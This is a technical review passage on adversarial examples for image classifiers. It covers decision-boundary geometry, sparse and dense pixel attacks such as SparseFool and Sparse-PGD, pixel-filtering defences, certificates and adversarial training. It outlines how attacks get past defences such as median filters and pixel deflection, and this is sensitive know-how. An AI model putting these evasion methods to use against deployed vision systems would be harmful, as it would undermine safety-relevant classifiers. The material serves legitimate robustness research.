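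If the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 and the slopes along each coordinate follow a Laplace distribution, the ℓ∞ distance is only about two thirds of a grey level. To first order, an attacker could also cross the boundary by changing only the steepest coordinate, by 0.91 of its range.

### Attacks that use only some directions

Restricting an attacker to a few random directions increases the size of the perturbation needed by less than one might expect. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for a flat boundary, an attacker who can choose the best combination of n random directions needs an ℓ2 change about √(d/n) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, where d is the number of input dimensions.

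If a perturbation is confined to a subspace, only the part of the gradient inside that subspace helps it reach the decision boundary. A random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space contains, on average, n/d of the gradient's squared length, or about √(n/d) of its length. The perturbation must therefore be about √(d/n) times as long as an unrestricted one. This factor is 10 for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions and about 55 for a single random direction in a 32×32 colour image.

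For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues add a condition. They define the curvature κ through the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. If r is the distance from the image to the boundary, the condition is roughly

κr ≤ 0.2 n/d.

The restricted attacker has to travel about r√(d/n), where r is the distance to the boundary. Over a distance s, a boundary bends away from its flat approximation by up to about κs²/2, so over the attacker's distance it bends by up to about κr²d/(2n). The condition keeps this bend below a tenth of r. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the smallest ball must therefore have a radius of at least about 500r.

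The prediction held up well in standard networks. Fawzi and colleagues measured the ratio of restricted to unrestricted perturbation length on 1,000 images for each of four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. When perturbations were restricted to a quarter of the dimensions, the average ratio was within 1% of √(d/n). When they were restricted to a hundredth, the formula predicts a ratio of 10, and the averages ranged from 10.4 to 11.0. The researchers could not measure κ directly in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices showed nearly flat boundaries except where the regions of different wrong classes met.

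Any n coordinates also span a subspace, but it is aligned with the pixel axes, so its usefulness to an attacker depends on how concentrated the gradient is. The next table shows how much larger the perturbation must be, to first order, when the attacker may change only 1% of the coordinates.

| Gradient | ℓ2, random 1% | ℓ2, best 1% | ℓ∞, random 1% | ℓ∞, best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal in size | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
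| Gaussian | 10 | 3.4 | 100 | 28 |
| Laplace | 10 | 2.5 | 100 | 18 |
| One non-zero slope | impossible for 99% of sets | 1 | impossible for 99% of sets | 1 |

An attacker who chooses coordinates well does much better than one who picks them at random, even when the gradient is spread over half of them. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) generalizes this to two-class classifiers, including ReLU networks. It proves lower bounds on the share of images for which a perturbation within a given subspace can fool the classifier. The bounds depend on the ratio of the classifier's output to the ℓ2 norm of its gradient, and on how well the subspace lines up with the gradients.

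### Random sets of coordinates in practice

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the random case with several norms. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they chose n coordinates at random and ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent on only those coordinates.

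For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, success depended almost entirely on one number,

ε(n/d)^(1/q).

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the success of an attack that can change n of the d coordinates depends on ε·n/d, so an attack on a tenth of the coordinates requires ten times the ε. A dense attack at 1/255 should succeed about as often as an attack at 10/255 on a random tenth of the coordinates, or at 100/255 on a random hundredth. Under an ℓ2 limit, n/d is raised to the power ½, as in the result of Fawzi and colleagues, so a tenth of the coordinates requires 3.2 times the ε. Godfrey and colleagues derive both cases from a linear classifier by including only the available part of the gradient in the denominator of the distance formula.

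If a few coordinates held all the sensitivity, the average gradient within a random set would still follow this rule, but the success rates would not. With ten such coordinates, a random tenth of the image would miss all of them 35% of the time, and the attack would then fail at any ε. With 50, this would happen 0.5% of the time. Godfrey and colleagues report that success drops markedly only when the attacker has less than about 10% of the dimensions. That is hard to reconcile with a handful of decisive coordinates, although we can't tell from it whether there are a hundred or a thousand. On MNIST, random subspaces unrelated to the pixel axes gave similar results to random sets of pixels, which also suggests that few individual pixels were decisive.

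The ℓ1 case fits less well. The exponent becomes zero, so the number of available coordinates shouldn't matter. This was roughly true while the attacker had a substantial share of them, but success fell when the sets became very small. The steepest coordinate in a large random sample is usually nearly as steep as the steepest overall. With Laplace slopes and 3,072 coordinates, a random tenth would still contain one about 73% as steep. The attack may also have contributed to the poor fit, since its success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet sometimes declined as ε grew, which a well-optimised attack should avoid.

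### Following a flat boundary to a few pixels

If the decision boundary is flat, a sparse perturbation is easy to find by changing the coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes until the margin reaches zero. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard) bases an attack on this idea.

1. Find a nearby point on the boundary with DeepFool, an ℓ2 attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it.
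2. Compute the gradient there, and treat the boundary as a flat surface at right angles to it.
3. Move the coordinate with the steepest slope far enough to reach that surface. If it hits the end of its valid range first, leave it there and continue with the next steepest.
4. If the network still gives the original answer, repeat from the altered image.

Modas and colleagues expected one round to be enough, as it would be on an exactly flat boundary. In many cases a single round did not reach another class, which they attribute to boundaries being only locally flat, so they added more rounds. They also aimed somewhat beyond the estimated boundary, which took fewer rounds but changed more pixels.

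With those corrections, the attack fooled two standard CIFAR-10 networks on every image, changing a median of 1.07% and 1.27% of the pixels, or 11 and 13 of 1,024. On four ImageNet networks, the medians ranged from 0.14% to 0.29%. Setting the same number of randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255 fooled the ImageNet networks on only 10% to 18% of images. The flat approximation is evidently good enough to find useful pixels, but not the best ones. In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, a version of the one-pixel attack that added pixels until it succeeded needed only about two.

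The flat approximation is less reliable for sparse attacks because they move the input further. In the Laplace row of the first table, the shortest perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.5 and the best ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.71. Changing 12 coordinates by half their range gives an ℓ2 length of 1.73.

Two example photographs in *SparseFool* provide a small test of whether other pixels can replace those with the steepest gradients. Modas and colleagues limited how much the attack could change each colour value and recorded the share of pixels it changed.

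| Largest change allowed, in grey levels | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 0.227% | 0.169% |
| 30 | 1.058% | 0.839% |
| 10 | 4.296% | 3.202% |

Tightening the limit from 30 levels to 10 multiplied the number of pixels by 4.1 in one photograph and 3.8 in the other. With a flat boundary, the factor would be 3 if every pixel had the same slope and about 4 if the slopes followed a Laplace distribution, because each added pixel would then have a smaller slope than the last. If a few pixels had held nearly all the sensitivity, the attack should have needed far more pixels or failed. Two photographs can't establish a rule, but Shirian and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. In ℓ1 attacks of equal total size on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, capping the change to each coordinate at 4/255 raised the median effective number of changed coordinates from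 215 to 1,770. The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of the images where the capped one did, so for most of those images both attacks crossed the boundary at the same ℓ1 size.

Modas and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with ℓ∞ adversarial training. The share of pixels changed by the attack rose from 1.27% to 2.44%, or from 13 pixels to 25, which they describe as a slight change. The share nearly doubled, but that is a modest rise for a defence that greatly increases the ℓ∞ distance. A more concentrated gradient would produce this pattern, because its largest entries would then shrink less than its ℓ1 norm.

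### Where boundaries bend

Paiton and colleagues used a more demanding test of flatness. After finding the shortest perturbation for an image, they looked for the shortest one at right angles to it, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the tenth perturbation was still no longer than 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images.

Exactly flat boundaries couldn't produce 50 such directions. The shortest perturbation to a flat boundary follows the boundary's gradient, and any direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. A ten-class network has at most nine boundaries around an image, so an exact search would stop after at most nine directions. The actual search was approximate and had to keep pixels within their valid range, which could allow a few more. But it found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image, so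 the boundaries are very probably curved.

They also measured curvature directly, in networks with smooth units in place of ReLUs. It was much larger along the directions their attack had found than along random ones. A boundary can therefore be almost flat along random directions and still curve along the ones an attacker would choose, which explains why SparseFool needs several rounds despite the near-perfect √(d/n) results of Fawzi and colleagues. Adversarial training made boundaries flatter, especially near the image.

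Random directions within the 50-dimensional subspaces usually led to a boundary at a similar distance, so adversarial images fill broad regions around an image. This counts against the early idea that they sit in rare, isolated pockets. However, Paiton and colleagues excluded directions that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values, and these made up as much as 60% of directions for the standard network.

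### Why the valid pixel range matters

A boundary can be close to an image even if it can't be reached by changing a particular coordinate alone, because that coordinate reaches the end of its valid range first. For the fully oblique boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the ℓ1 distance is 27.7, so an attacker who changed only one coordinate would have to change it by almost 28 times its range.

When Modas and colleagues adapted DeepFool to ℓ1, their attack fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet image while changing only 0.037% of the pixels, about 19 of 50,176. But many of the new values were outside the valid range, and clipping them to it cut the success rate to 13%. Clipping after every step of the attack was no better. SparseFool stays within the range by moving to another coordinate when one reaches its limit. It succeeded on every image but changed 0.18% of the pixels, about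 five times as many. Pixel counts from attacks that ignore the valid range therefore make a classifier look far more dependent on a few pixels than it is.

Dense attacks rarely push pixel values outside the valid range, because they change each pixel by only a few grey levels. Clipping can still distort measurements of geometry. Paiton and colleagues checked the perturbations that two earlier studies of MNIST boundaries had treated as mutually perpendicular, and found that no pair was perpendicular after clipping.

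### The size of the region that a class occupies

Another way to study boundaries is to measure how much of image space lies on each side. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% probability. They started from images of uniform random noise and followed the gradient until each image reached that level. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread over by applying the ratio used for the effective number of coordinates to the variances along the images' principal directions.

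For a standard CIFAR-10 network, a class region had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a single class had about 10. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust. On ImageNet, the class regions of a standard ResNet-50 had over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples exist because each class region fills so much of image space that every image is close to every class region.

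These numbers are harder to interpret because the starting images are uniform noise, which already varies almost equally in all 3,072 dimensions. Images that move only slightly from their starting points will therefore score near the maximum. The high figure for standard networks may mainly show that a confident answer for any class lies a short distance from almost any noise image. Consistent with this, the squared ℓ2 distance from the noise to the region was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest, while two random noise images are about 512 apart by the same measure. In a check on one class, distances from real photographs followed the same pattern.

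The dimension of a region is not evidence about influential pixels, because rotating image space doesn't change the score. An axis-aligned boundary and an oblique one therefore give the same result. A classifier that depended on only one of the 3,072 coordinates would score about 3,071 by this method, even though its gradient had an effective number of 1.

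## Defences that target individual pixels

Many defences protect individual pixels by removing or smoothing suspicious ones, or by limiting how much any one pixel can affect the model's output. If a few pixels cause the vulnerability, these defences should weaken both dense and sparse attacks. If the vulnerability is spread across many pixels, they should have little effect on dense attacks and should stop a sparse attack only until the attacker chooses other pixels. If individual pixels are the wrong unit to protect, these defences should fail against changes to groups of pixels.

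### Masking the steepest coordinates

If the slopes of a 32×32 colour image follow a Laplace distribution, the steepest 1% of its coordinates (31 of them) account for 5.6% of the total slope size. A defender who fixes those coordinates at a harmless value reduces the first-order effect of a dense attack by only 5.6%, and the attacker can compensate by raising ε from 8/255 to about 8.5/255. If the slopes are Gaussian, the reduction is only 3.6%.

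If a five-pixel attack changes the 15 coordinates with the largest gradients, masking those coordinates removes the whole perturbation, provided the attacker chose the pixels before the defender masked them. An attacker who knows about the mask can instead change the 15 coordinates with the next-largest gradients.

| Attack | No mask | Attacker unaware of the mask | Attacker who knows the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
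| Dense, 8/255 | 96 units | 91 | 91 |
| Five pixels, full range | 94 units | 0 | 66 |

The informed attacker needs 22 coordinates instead of 15 to get back to 94 units, which means seven or eight pixels instead of five. This calculation assumes that the classifier works as well with the holes as without them, and that slopes predict the effect of full-range changes, which they often don't. Even so, it shows why testing against an unaware attacker can make a pixel defence look far better than it is.

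### Filtering and replacing pixels

*Progressive Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning as a Service* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests the few-pixel view almost directly. It assumes that a defender needs to filter only a small share of an image's pixels. The defence looks for "sensitive points", pixels that, if changed, would most reduce the network's confidence, using the same kind of evolutionary search as the one-pixel attack. It then replaces each one with the average of its neighbours.

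They applied the filter to 10,000 dense adversarial images for each attack. The table shows how many of these the filter returned to the correct class on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The last column gives the most a defender could remove by picking the steepest pixels, assuming that the slopes follow a Laplace distribution and that the three slopes in each pixel are equal in size.

| Pixels filtered | Recovered, projected gradient descent | Recovered, fast gradient sign method | Share of the gradient in the steepest pixels |
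|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 52.2% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 14.5% | 70.1% | 20% |
| 100 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 32% |

Filtering 1% of the pixels had almost no effect against projected gradient descent, and filtering 10% restored the correct classification for about one image in five. This is roughly what one would expect if thousands of small changes cause the misclassification.

The results against the one-step attack look very different. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attack's larger changes make the sensitive points easier to find. Alternatively, many one-step images may lie just past the decision boundary, where smoothing almost any pixels would bring them back. Filtering the same number of randomly chosen pixels would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the attacks were not adapted to the filter.

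Pixel deflection, which Prakash and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, mostly in regions that matter little to the classification, and then removes noise from the whole image. It does this without trying to find the attacked pixels. The idea is that natural images tolerate this kind of corruption better than adversarial perturbations do.

Athalye and Carlini tested the defence later that year against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker has to deal with random replacements and with some processing that has no useful gradient. To handle the randomness, the attacker averages gradients over many runs. Where the processing has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if the processing had left the image unchanged. This works because the processed image closely resembles the original. The attack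 reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

A median filter is a cleaner defence against isolated pixels. A 3×3 filter replaces each value with the median of the nine values in the block centred on it. A single extreme value cannot be the median, so a lone white pixel on a dark background disappears.

An attacker can still get changes past the filter by grouping them together or making them smooth. The attacker must control at least five of the nine inputs to control an output value, so altering 20 pixels scattered far apart achieves almost nothing. If the same 20 pixels form a solid 4×5 block, the filter removes only the four corners and leaves 16 altered pixels. A faint, smooth pattern also passes through, because all nine values shift together and the middle one shifts with them.

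Faint changes to a small part of an image can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, attacked a standard ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, by adding a pattern in the shape of a letter A. The letter covered 1,747 pixels, about 3.5% of the image, and the attack could change each value by at most 8/255. Accuracy fell from 83% to 2%. With a circle of 208 pixels, accuracy was 44% under the same limit and 9% under a limit of 64/255. A filter that removes extreme values would remove little of the letter, because its changes are faint.

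### Making every pixel count equally

A defender can also try to make a model about equally sensitive to every pixel, instead of protecting the most sensitive ones. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) argue that a model is less robust if an attacker needs to change fewer inputs, so training should spread sensitivity evenly across the inputs. They use a Bayesian neural network, which draws its weights at random from a learned distribution, so each run on the same image uses a slightly different network.

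For each draw, they compute the gradient of the output and divide it by its ℓ2 norm to get a direction u of length 1. They then combine up to three penalties:

- The mean penalty adds up the squares of each coordinate's average value of u over the draws, so it is low when different draws have gradients in different directions.
- The variance penalty pushes every coordinate of u towards the same variance, 1/d.
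- The non-sparse penalty rewards a large ℓ1 norm of u.

Because u has length 1, its squared ℓ1 norm equals the effective number of coordinates. Training with the non-sparse penalty therefore directly favours a gradient spread across many coordinates.

Evening out the gradient across input coordinates while keeping its ℓ2 norm fixed should help against sparse attacks and hurt against dense ones. If the slopes are Laplace-distributed at first and then become equal in magnitude, the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows by a factor of about 1.41, which brings a flat boundary 29% closer under an ℓ∞ limit. A sparse attacker would have to change several times as many coordinates to cross that boundary.

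Yet Bender and colleagues report better results on CIFAR-10 than an earlier Bayesian network that used adversarial training. The mean penalty may explain this better than evenness does. If the gradients of K draws are equally long and point in unrelated directions, their average is only about 1/√K as long, so an attack on the averaged answer has a much smaller gradient to follow. That gain would be real, but it would come from differences between the draws, even if each gradient were concentrated in a few pixels.

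Randomness can also make adversarial perturbations harder to find without removing them. The paper discusses this risk and describes a warning sign: attacks without access to the model succeed where attacks with full access fail.

Shrinking the whole gradient, rather than targeting individual pixels, is a more direct way to make a network robust to small changes spread across many pixels. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an ImageNet transformer with a penalty on the gradient's ℓ1 norm. It kept 51.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training, and used about 60% as much computation. The penalty worked only in networks with smooth units, and a ResNet-50 with ReLUs could not be both accurate and robust under it.

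### Certificates from random subsets

All of these results depend on which attacks the experimenters tried, whereas a certificate proves that no attack within a given limit can change the model's answer. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes certificates as lower bounds on robustness and attacks as upper bounds.

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a certificate of robustness to sparse attacks. The method classifies an image many times, each time showing the network only a small random subset of the pixels and marking the rest as missing. It then chooses the class with the most votes.

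Suppose that the image has N pixels, each vote uses s of them, and an attacker changes k. A vote can change only if its subset includes at least one changed pixel. The share of subsets that avoid all k is

C(N − k, s) / C(N, s) ≈ (1 − s/N)^k,

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s pixels from N. Let Δ be the remaining share. The attacker can take at most Δ of the votes away from the leading class and give them to another. If the leading class has more than ½ + Δ of the votes, it still has a majority afterwards, whatever the attacker does.

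The table works this out for votes that each use 75 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

| Pixels changed | Votes that could change | Votes the leading class needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| 9 | 49.7% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | no share is enough |

In practice, the defender can't count the votes from every subset, so they estimate the vote shares from a random sample and allow for statistical error. Using fewer pixels per vote lets the certificate cover more changes but makes each vote less accurate.

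Levine and Feizi certified more than half of MNIST digits against any change to eight pixels, and their median certificate on ImageNet covered 16 pixels. Jia and colleagues later extended the method to a classifier's top few answers. On ImageNet, they guaranteed that the correct class stayed among the top three for 69.2% of images when an attacker could change five pixels.

The proof doesn't use the gradient, so it holds regardless of which pixels are most sensitive. The defence works because small random subsets of pixels usually contain enough information to identify the class, which is evidence that the useful information is spread widely. But the certificate does not cover dense attacks, which alter every pixel in every subset.

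### Detecting attacks without looking at pixels

A detector can avoid choosing a unit by examining the network's internal activity. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer. One statistic measures how widely the batch spreads out in that layer. The other measures how the activity varies when random noise is added to each image several times, because adversarial images tend to be less stable. The method sets its alarm threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together and recomputing the statistics, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

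On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged essentially every batch of ten images made with projected gradient descent at 4/255, compared with 75% for the best competing method. When the attacker also tried to minimise the detector's statistic, it still flagged 82% of batches of ten and nearly all batches of 20. When the spread statistic was used alone, its detection rate fell from 100% to 19% under an attack designed to evade it, so most of the detector's resistance to evasion came from combining the two statistics.

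Zhou and colleagues tested ℓ0 attacks as well as dense ones. The method doesn't depend on how many pixels an attack changes, but it does depend on how many images in a batch are adversarial. It flagged only 35% of batches of 50 that contained ten adversarial images, so an attacker who needs only one success can avoid detection by submitting a few adversarial images among those of ordinary users. The method also can't identify which image caused an alarm, and a harmless change in the incoming images, such as a different camera, could trigger one.

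### How robust training fares against sparse attacks

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself rather than protecting chosen pixels. Researchers can test how vulnerability to changes in a few pixels relates to vulnerability to small changes across many pixels by training a model against one kind of attack and evaluating it under the other.

Zhong and Liu measured the robust accuracy of several CIFAR-10 models with sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three attacks. They also trained models on sparse perturbations. sAT and sTRADES both train on Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD attack. sTRADES also includes ordinary images in its objective and penalises the network when its predictions change under attack. PGD₀, an older sparse attack, follows the gradient and then keeps only k changed pixels.

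| Training | 10 pixels changed | 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞, four models | 23% to 25% | 5% to 7% |
| ℓ2, four models | 31% to 44% | 5% to 14% |
| ℓ1, two models | 43% to 46% | 17% |
| PGD₀, two models | 14% to 15% | 2% to 5% |
| sAT | 57% | 36% |
| sTRADES | 72% | 62% |

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports similar results for the GRS search attack with 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 3.1% to 8.5% for five ℓ∞-trained models and 6.4% to 11.8% for four ℓ2-trained models, compared with 34.8% for sAT and 58.0% for sTRADES.

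Dense training helps against ten-pixel attacks, but most of the benefit is gone at 20 pixels. One reason comes from the first-order calculation. If slopes follow a Laplace distribution and each pixel moves by half its range, changing the best ten pixels has the effect of a dense change of about 7/255, and changing the best 20 has the effect of about 12/255. The ℓ∞ models were trained against changes of up to 8/255, which covers the ten-pixel effect but not the 20-pixel one. Their gradients are also more concentrated than those of standard models, so a sparse attacker can exploit a larger share of their remaining sensitivity.

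The order of the three dense kinds of training also makes sense. To first order, training against ℓ∞ attacks penalises the sum of all the slopes, while training against ℓ1 attacks penalises only the largest slope, which matters most to a sparse attacker. Zhong and Liu note that ℓ1 attacks tend to produce fairly sparse perturbations. But the models differ in architecture and training data, so the order is only suggestive.

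On ImageNet, ℓ∞ training seems to give convolutional networks hardly any protection. When GRS changed 20 pixels, two ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 models kept 20.3% and 16.9% accuracy, compared with 17.2% for the standard one. The comparison is slightly unfair to the robust models, which are less accurate on ordinary images. An ℓ∞-trained transformer did much better, at 44.6%.

### Why sparse training can mislead an attack

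Testing against a weak attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. One PGD₀ model kept 56% accuracy under the attack it was trained on but only 2.4% under the ensemble, less than any model trained on dense attacks.

A network can do well against the attack used in its training by becoming less sensitive to large changes in any pixel. It can also do well if its gradients change so that the attack picks harmless pixels, even though changing other pixels would still fool the network. Training rewards both equally because it only tests the network on the images that the attack produces.

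*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reduced the training attack from 20 steps to one to save time. The resulting network classified 90.4% of images correctly under that one-step attack, compared with 77.5% of ordinary images. Under the ensemble of attacks, it classified none correctly. The network had presumably learned to use the training attack's changes as a clue to the right answer.

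In ℓ∞ training, a similar failure occurs when the one-step attack changes pixels by the wrong amount. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this explained the sparse case by scaling the perturbation between zero and full strength, but accuracy never fell below 69%. The problem was instead the location of the changes, because the one-step attack and the ensemble changed almost entirely different pixels. This mismatch can't occur with a dense attack, which changes every pixel.

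Sparse training is also unstable. A tiny change in the network's weights can move the worst perturbation to a different set of pixels, which abruptly changes the direction of training. On CIFAR-10, these models train against up to 120 changed pixels, or 360 coordinates, so the differences between two perturbations can add up to 720 across all coordinates. For two dense perturbations at 8/255, the total is at most 193. Softening the target labels and including some ordinary images in the training objective smooths out some of these jumps. With both changes, plus random noise on the training images, one-step training reached 63.0% accuracy against the ensemble in 50 minutes. The best 20-step version reached 65.5% in more than five hours.

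Training on longer attacks doesn't eliminate misleading gradients. The table shows accuracy with 20 changed pixels for the two models trained on the 20-step attack.

| Attack | Main guide to the search | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | Gradient | 81.2% | 88.3% |
| Sparse-PGD, better of two versions | Gradient | 75.3% | 81.7% |
| CornerSearch | Trial of each pixel | 52.1% | 69.9% |
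| Sparse-AutoAttack | Gradient and random search | 36.2% | 61.7% |
| GRS | Gradient proposals, checked by the loss | 34.8% | 58.0% |

sAT's measured accuracy is twice as high under Sparse-PGD alone as under the ensemble. Nearly all of the ensemble's success on these models comes from its random search, which never uses the gradient. Gradients are misleading on both models, so GRS depends on its check of the loss. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that without this check, the same search leaves 87.2% of images unbroken on sTRADES instead of 58.0%.

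### Groups of pixels

Even the lowest figures in that table are too high. Zhong and Liu also attacked their models with square patches, where the attacker chooses each patch's position and can set its pixels to any valid value. Under two 3×3 patches, sTRADES kept 46.7% accuracy. They present this as a model failing against a kind of perturbation it had not trained on.

Two 3×3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, so any perturbation confined to them is also allowed under the 20-pixel limit. The true robust accuracy of sTRADES with 20 changed pixels therefore can't exceed 46.7%, although the ensemble left 61.7% accuracy and GRS left 58.0%. GRS used a different sample of test images, but sampling error can't explain a gap this large.

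The gap is much wider on larger images. An sAT model for ImageNet-100 kept 61.2% accuracy when the attacker could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when the attacker was limited to two 10×10 patches, which also contain 200 pixels. So about five sixths of its apparent robustness came from the first attack failing to find a good set of pixels.

This supports the view that the single pixel is the wrong unit. A search that swaps pixels one or a few at a time may miss a block whose pixels matter mainly in combination, so training a network on what the search finds may not teach it to resist blocks. Training on patches raised accuracy against two 3×3 patches from 46.7% to 72.3% on CIFAR-10, and against two 10×10 patches from 10.0% to 35.8% on ImageNet-100.

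### Resisting dense and sparse attacks together

The tests of sAT and sTRADES used sparse attacks, so they leave open how these models would fare against dense ones. First-order reasoning suggests that real sparse robustness should bring some dense robustness with it. Suppose that no change to 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, each moving by half its range, is enough to bring the margin m to zero. Half the sum of the 60 slopes involved must then be less than m. The average slope in the whole image can't be larger than the average in the steepest 20 pixels, so the gradient's ℓ1 norm is less than

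2m × 3,072/60 ≈ 102m.

A dense attack would need an ε of at least 1/102, or about 2.5/255. That is the worst case, in which all slopes are equal. With Laplace slopes, it would need about 12/255.

This reasoning may not hold for a non-linear network. If the network ignores any pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours, as a median filter does, even large isolated changes have no effect, while faint changes work as well as before. This kind of robustness to sparse attacks would not imply robustness to dense ones. Robustness to dense attacks also guarantees little about sparse ones, even to first order, because a model can have a small total slope with most of it concentrated in 20 pixels.

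The first-order analysis allows for a model that resists both kinds of attack, since shrinking every slope weakens both, but such a model is hard to train. Recent methods that combine several limits mostly cover ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They report union accuracy, the share of images the model still classifies correctly under all three kinds of attack. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mix of specialised sub-networks, reached 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, against 15.9% and 37.5% for the best earlier methods in its comparison. *S2O* (2026) improved union accuracy on CIFAR-10 by adding a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. Neither paper included an ℓ0 attack when measuring union accuracy.

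Robustness to ℓ1 attacks is only a partial substitute for robustness to attacks that change a few pixels, because an ℓ1 limit allows perturbations that spread over thousands of coordinates. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1-trained models kept just 17% accuracy with 20 changed pixels. Testing with ℓ1 attacks does reveal a weakness that ℓ∞ tests miss. In a study of ten public models, *Auto-ART* (2026) found that accuracy under the worst of several limits was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than under ℓ∞ alone, and that ℓ1 attacks consistently damaged ℓ∞-trained models the most.
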